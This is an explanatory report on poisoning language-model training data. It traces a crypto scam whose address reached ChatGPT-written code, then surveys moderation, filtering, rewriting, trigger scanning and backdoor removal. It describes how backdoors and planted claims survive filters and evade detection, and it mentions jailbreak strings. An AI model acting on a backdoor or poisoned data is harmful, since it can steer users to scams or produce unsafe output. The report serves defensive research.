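The group became interested in the problem after an incident in November 2024, when a man asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency on a trading platform that used the Solana blockchain. The platform had no official interface for such programs. ChatGPT wrote a program that sent a scam service his wallet's private key, the secret code that controls the wallet's contents. The program did not work at first, and he fixed it over several rounds with ChatGPT's help. Within 30 minutes of running the final version, he had lost about $2,500.

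The scammers had advertised their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust, with documentation that closely matched what he asked for. Like the propagandists who publish on obscure subjects, they had written about something that no official source covered. Legitimate services do not ask for a private key, but a beginner may not know that.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT learned the address in training. Chen and colleagues give October 2023 as the training cutoff of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. A security firm quoted in CryptoRank's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* said the GitHub account promoting the scam had created its repositories in "recent months". If ChatGPT used GPT-4o and the scam was as new as this suggests, the address probably came from a web search. But the scam may have appeared elsewhere earlier, or OpenAI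 may have updated the model with newer data.

### Planted for models or for people

The same scam is the best candidate for a deliberate attempt to poison coding models. Netcraft found dozens of GitHub repositories promoting the fake service, shared by false accounts with detailed biographies, profile pictures and believable coding activity. It concluded that the attackers had designed the accounts so that AI training pipelines would collect them. But convincing accounts also fool human programmers, so these details don't establish whether the scammers were targeting models, people or both. SC Media described the target more cautiously as the "training data or search functions" of coding assistants.

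Netcraft found at least five victims who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some apparently with the help of AI coding tools. It took this as proof that the campaign was working, but the victims could have found the code through an ordinary search. Security Boulevard reported in *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) that it was unclear how well such efforts worked. These projects could now spread the address further if a developer trains a model on them. Their owners meant no harm, so this would be a case of toxic data even if the scammers' own repositories were poison.

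Most of the scam addresses in the wider audit were probably toxic data too. Fraudsters normally build such sites to deceive people, and nothing in the audit shows that they were targeting models.

In the audit, all four models produced addresses on the same 2,029 malicious domains, and Chen and colleagues infer that the companies had collected the same scams from the public web. This is plausible, but the models also received the same requests, some of which named the sites. Models sometimes invent likely-sounding domains, as Netcraft's login test showed, and scammers choose such names for their sites, so some matches could be coincidences. A search of the training data could settle this, but OpenAI has not released the data for its models.

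### No confirmed attack on a deployed model

As of early December 2026, no one is publicly confirmed to have caused a security failure in a deployed model by planting text in its pretraining data. *Data poisoning*, by the security company Vectra AI, says that none of the surveys and analyst reports the company checked gave a figure for how often poisoning happens. Warnings to businesses still depend on laboratory results. For example, Anand's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026) cites the 250-document study as evidence that a small number of files can create a backdoor.

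Several reported cases resemble data poisoning but involve another route or lack confirmation. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a false article ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours, which is too fast for pretraining, so they probably retrieved the article when answering. In June 2026, according to the news site Forkast, a worm called Miasma reached coding agents through a compromised account and settings files in code repositories. The agents' tools acted on those files when a user opened the repository folder, so the attack did not depend on anything a model had learned.

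The AI security company Lakera claims that social media posts turned a Twitter user's handle into a "universal backdoor" in a model. If the model learned this in pretraining, it would show that public posts can create a working trigger. But the claim relies on a post on X and remains unconfirmed, and the people discussing the user online may not have intended to train a model.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. Banerjee, who writes about AI policy, points out that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage, and that victims are reluctant to publicise it. A backdoor could also remain unused for years. These arguments apply best to spies, who want to stay hidden. If criminals used poisoned models to steal money from many people, the victims would have records of their chats and the code they ran, as the man who lost $2,500 did. Investigators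 could then ask the developer to search its corpus for the address, check when the crawler had collected it, and test the model with web search switched off.

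## Preventing, detecting and removing poisoned data

Website owners and model developers can act against poisoned text at every stage, from when it is posted to after a model is trained on it. Acting early is usually easier. A moderator can delete a comment in seconds, but deleting it after training does not undo the changes to the model's billions of parameters.

### Moderation and accounts

Sites can keep poisoned comments out of a corpus by blocking them or removing them before a crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues suggest that site owners require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and use tools that flag repetitive or unusual comments. In their formula, these measures lower P(injectable), the chance that an outsider can place text on a page.

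WordPress could make a large difference by closing new sites to anonymous comments by default. In the group's count, it ran 85 percent of the pages with comment systems and 79 percent of those that accepted comments without an account. Its default settings let strangers comment in the group's tests. If WordPress changed that default, some casual readers would stop commenting, and attackers could still create accounts.

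Reddit requires an account to post and moderates what people write, but users still see spam there more than 23 million times a day, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*. In July 2026, Reddit announced new measures against spam, which includes covert marketing by companies that want chatbots to mention them. Its software checks for suspicious signs when someone creates an account, and language models search posts for coordinated hype. Reddit may also ask an account that looks automated to prove that a person runs it, but PPC Land reports that such checks are rare.

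Reddit said that its systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, and that users saw 20 percent less spam than a year earlier. The first figure excludes spam that the systems missed, and both figures cover all kinds of spam. Volunteer moderators made more than 52 percent of all removals in the second half of 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) draws on interviews with fifteen of these moderators about AI-generated posts, and its title suggests that they thought they were failing to catch many of them.

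Marketers have already adapted to moderation. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company helps brands get into chatbot answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's posts within a day and that Reddit had since removed some of them. She responded by continuing to post new ones. Some of her customers also started their own Reddit forums, which made them the moderators. Removing a post quickly is more useful against retrieval than against training, because removal doesn't delete copies that crawlers have already made.

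### Hashes, snapshots and records of origin

In May 2025, the NSA (2025), a US intelligence agency, released guidance on protecting AI data that it wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The full text (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) includes the main remedies that Carlini and colleagues had proposed for expired domains and badly timed Wikipedia snapshots.

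For datasets that are lists of web addresses, the agencies recommend hashes. They also recommend that publishers periodically download the items again and inspect any that have changed. A publisher could then approve a harmless change, such as a resized picture, and issue a new hash, though this would take a lot of work for a list of 400 million pictures.

For Wikipedia and similar sites, the agencies recommend randomised or delayed snapshots. They acknowledge that these measures depend on editors recognising bad edits. A slightly wrong date in an obscure article is harder to spot than a crude insult.

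The guidance also recommends a signed record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. People can add entries but can't alter old ones. If a developer learns that someone has poisoned a travel blog, they can use the record to find which documents came from that blog and which models were trained on them, but not to check whether the blog's claims were true.

These measures do little to protect ordinary crawled pages, which have no trusted editor and no approved original to compare with a hash. For such pages, the agencies suggest that a developer trust an item only if it appears on many websites. If a developer required five, an attacker would need to post the green lighthouse claim on about 125 sites, because each comment has about a 4 percent chance of reaching the corpus. That is more work but still feasible, and the developer would lose any true fact that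 fewer than five sites mention.

Organisations that can't check crawled data properly should avoid it for now, according to the agencies' guidance. That may be sensible for a hospital or a government department, but developers of large language models can hardly follow it when Common Crawl supplies most or all of some corpora. For these developers, the agencies describe filtering as "a best-effort endeavor" and say prescribing exact methods is impractical.

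Their recommendation to outnumber poisoned examples with clean data now looks weaker than it did in May 2025. Adding clean text on the same subject can help against a false claim, because it lowers the claim's share of the training text on that subject. But adding clean data does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger, as the 250-document experiment showed five months later.

### Treating comments separately

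Most curation software evaluates a web page as a whole, so a false comment can be accepted because the article above it is good. Graf and colleagues had a language model write a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, then added it to a copy of a web page. The quality classifier gave the page a score about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

The group suggests that extraction software should recognise comments and either remove them or filter them separately. Removing them all would block this route almost completely, but it would also discard a lot of useful text, since comment sections and forums make up about 8 percent of the tokens in one cleaned sample of Common Crawl. Separate filters would keep more of this text, but they would have to classify texts of a few dozen words, which contain little information for a classifier to use.

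A developer could also flag or give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare copies of a page from different crawls. If the lighthouse comment is missing in March and present in June, the software can mark the new text for closer inspection. Many pages can be compared this way, because most pages in a crawl come from addresses that Common Crawl has visited before. But most new comments are harmless, and if an attacker comments on a new article, there may be no earlier copy to compare. A simpler option is to keep the oldest copy of each page instead of the newest, although the corpus would then miss later corrections. Graf and colleagues tested none of their proposals, so nobody knows how much poison they would catch or how much good text would be lost.

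### Rewriting pages with another model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, to turn untidy text into clear prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. They put four types of poison into pages that had passed the quality filters, split the pages into passages of up to 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia. Then they checked what was left:

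| Type of poison | What they looked for | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense after a trigger | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating earlier text after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A preference for one company or product | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting almost eliminated the nonsense because models tend to drop random characters when they paraphrase. But rewriting kept the meaning of about two thirds of the planted claims. To make up for these losses, an attacker would need about 83 times as many documents for the nonsense attack (1 ÷ 0.012), but only about 1.5 times as many for the claims (1 ÷ 0.653).

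The harmful answers fell between these extremes. Their content survived in 70 percent of documents, but the trigger usually disappeared. Training on the text without the trigger can't create a backdoor, though it could still make the model behave badly in general. The triggers in this test were artificial strings, but a trigger made of ordinary words, such as a company's name, would probably survive more often.

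Rewriting is a useful defence against crude backdoors, but it's expensive because the developer has to run another model over every page. That model can also add its own mistakes, and it turns informal writing into encyclopedia prose.

### Why fluent falsehoods are hard to filter

Many filters look for improbable text by measuring its perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the tokens low probabilities. Consider four passages of 20 tokens. The probabilities are invented, but they show the problem:

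| Passage | Probability of each token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| True sentence in standard English | 20% | 5 |
| The same sentence with one false word | 20%, except 2% for the false word | 5.6 |
| True sentence in a dialect the model has rarely seen | 5% | 20 |
| Random tokens | 0.002% | 50,000 |

A filter that removes everything scoring above 1,000 catches the nonsense and keeps the rest. To catch the false sentence, the developer would have to lower the limit below 5.6, which would also remove a great deal of ordinary text and nearly all of the dialect. The one false word barely affects the sentence's average because the model assigns high probabilities to the other 19. The filter measures how typical the wording is, so it can miss false statements that are worded normally.

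Attackers can also design triggers that keep text fluent. *BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Hindi classifiers, which sort texts such as product reviews into categories. Attacks succeeded up to 68.4 percent of the time when the trigger was one uncommon word, and up to 98.9 percent when it was a short, natural sentence. A filter that combined perplexity scores from several language models, without being given the trigger in advance, reduced average success by 46.4 percent for the word and 44.1 percent for the sentence. But the experiment used small labelled datasets, so it gives little idea of how such a filter would perform on a web corpus.

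A developer could defend against poisoning more directly by comparing claims in the training data with a trusted database, as Alber's group did with medical claims in model answers. This is much harder for a whole corpus, because many claims are opinions, predictions or facts that no database contains. Databases are also least likely to cover obscure subjects, which are the easiest to poison.

### The cost of filtering too much

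Even an accurate filter removes far more clean text than poison, because poison is so rare. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 90 percent of the poisoned documents but wrongly removes 1 percent of the clean ones. It removes 225 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones. The 25 poisoned documents that remain are probably too few for a simple backdoor, since 100 were not enough in the 250-document experiment. So the filter has worked, but it has removed about 44,000 clean documents for each poisoned one. The attacker can respond by posting ten times as many poisoned documents, which would leave 250 after filtering.

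A developer of an English model can easily spare 1 percent of its training text. The loss is more serious if that text comes mainly from particular groups, as it does when a filter removes writing in an unfamiliar dialect because it looks improbable. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning by Abeba Birhane and others that careless filters are "likely to censor and erase marginalized experiences". The language filter in the Dolma 3 pipeline keeps a page only if a classifier gives it more than a 65 percent chance of being English, so it may also reject pages that switch between English and another language. Layek and colleagues note that Hindi speakers often do this online.

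Developers of models for smaller languages have the hardest choice, because they have more reason to filter but start with less text. They may also lack the tools, since Layek and colleagues found little research on defences for Indian languages. These developers would probably do better to pay fluent speakers to check the most influential websites than to tighten an automatic filter built for English.

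### Searching a finished model for triggers

If poisoned data gets through, the developer can look for its effects in the trained model, but this is difficult because the tester doesn't know the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that many methods assume the tester has full access to the model and a small set of clean data.

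The simplest approach is to try many possible triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and counted how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. That takes about 3.6 million answers for one model and one behaviour. If the trigger were a pair of tokens from the same list, there would be 576 million pairs to try, which would take about 86 billion answers.

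Microsoft's scanner, called Trigger in the Haystack, narrows the search by using the model's memorisation of its training text. It has the model write freely, which may reproduce some of the poisoned text, and looks for strings that keep recurring. It then tests whether these strings are triggers by checking how they affect the model's output and internal activity.

Another approach is to watch the model's internal activity while it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into separate features. The researchers planted backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German, and looked for features that became active when the trigger was present. The best results for each approach come with different assumptions:

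| Method | Result | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trying tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | Planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17 | The behaviour to look for, and the trigger somewhere in the list |
| Microsoft's scanner | Found 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones | A fixed trigger, and a model that repeats some of its poison |
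| Internal features (*LLM Forensics*) | Almost perfect separation of prompts with and without the trigger | Examples that contain the trigger |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, and are the most impressive because the tester didn't have to know the trigger. They cover models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and backdoors that always produce the same output. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, which is harder to detect because the output varies. However, thirteen clean models are too few to establish the false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

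It is also unclear how often a model will reproduce the poisoned data it was trained on. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this part of the method on a model whose backdoor concerned the Harry Potter books. Only one of 512 freely written samples was related to the backdoor. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of clean ones might reproduce them even less often.

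Hughes and colleagues succeeded only because they had put the trigger in the list. Their test shows that a tester can often recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. They also tried three methods that use the model's parameters to construct likely triggers, but none found the planted one. The methods instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it. In one poisoned model, 97 percent of random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless.

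To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the group measured how strongly the input and the parameters jointly influence a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. They call this σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate string c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ small. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.8 removed most of the false alarms and nearly none of the real triggers.

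A tester may not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words can set off the same backdoor. In one model by Hughes and colleagues, a backdoor planted with phrases about Joe Biden also responded to the names of other American presidents. But in the German-switching experiment by Souly's group, a little training on clean data nearly stopped the backdoor from responding to similar phrases. A backdoor planted early in pretraining, with more clean training after it, might therefore respond to fewer phrases and be harder to find than the ones in these tests.

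Some poison has no unusual trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about one famous person, and mentioning that person was enough to trigger it. They point out that a search through tokens won't reveal this unless the searcher already suspects that person is the target. Planted brand preferences and false facts are similar, so developers have to look for them by asking the model about particular subjects.

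### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data is the easiest remedy, but backdoors fade at unpredictable rates, and some grow stronger. Training aimed at a known bad behaviour works better. In unlearning, for example, the developer trains the model to make a particular output less likely, while also training it on ordinary text to protect its other abilities. The developer must know the bad output, such as a scam address that the model sends users to, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

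*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes some success with targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The developer has to know what kind of behaviour to provoke, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues tried to cut backdoors out of a model by deleting some of its components. These are their results, with general ability measured by MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects on which guessing scores about 25 percent:

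| Backdoor | Amount deleted | Attack success | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | None | About 21% | About 58% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 50% | 7–10% | 43–45% |
| Negative tone | None | 46% | 58% |
| Negative tone | 50% | About 26% | About 44% |
| Negative tone | 90% | 61–81% | 24% |

Deleting half of the components weakened both backdoors but also lowered the models' test scores by about a quarter. When the group deleted 90 percent, the models scored no better than chance, yet the negative tone became more common. *LLM Forensics* used a more precise method, switching off selected features. This could suppress the change of language, though the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the response. The researchers had used the trigger to find these features, so a developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't find them this way.

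The most certain remedy is to remove the poisoned documents and train again from the beginning. This takes a lot of computation. Base training alone took about 1.2 million processor-hours for the larger Olmo 3 model. Retraining works only if the developer can find the poisoned documents, because otherwise the new model will learn the same backdoor from them.

There is no simple equivalent of a software patch for a poisoned model. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can replace it, leave the rest of the program alone and test the repair. Poisoning instead changes many parameters slightly, and those parameters also store other things the model has learned, so any correction may affect unrelated answers. The developer also can't be sure that a backdoor is gone, because it may only have stopped responding to the triggers the developer tested.

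The closest thing to a patch is a filter outside the model that blocks a known bad output, such as the scam address. A company can install one within hours on a chatbot it runs. But the backdoor remains in the model's parameters, and people who downloaded an open model won't have the filter unless they install it.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

Large AI companies have contributed to much of the research on poisoning. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote the study of expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots, Anthropic researchers took part in the 250-document experiment, and Microsoft built the trigger scanner. These publications help other developers, but they don't cover how the companies filtered the training data of particular commercial models, or how much poison those filters miss.

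The joint guidance says model developers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that these methods work. It also advises customers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. The certificate would be weak evidence on its own, because a company that never checked for poisoned data could truthfully say it knew of none.

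The Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for Olmo 3 and published the number of documents left after each filter. This allowed Graf and colleagues to measure how many planted comments would get through the filters, which they couldn't do for OpenAI's or Anthropic's private pipelines.

Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping their filters secret, since an attacker who knows the filters can test a text before posting it. However, Graf and colleagues got little help with this from the public filters. A company could also keep its filters secret and still report how well they work, by planting harmless test documents in its raw data and publishing the share that reached the final corpus.
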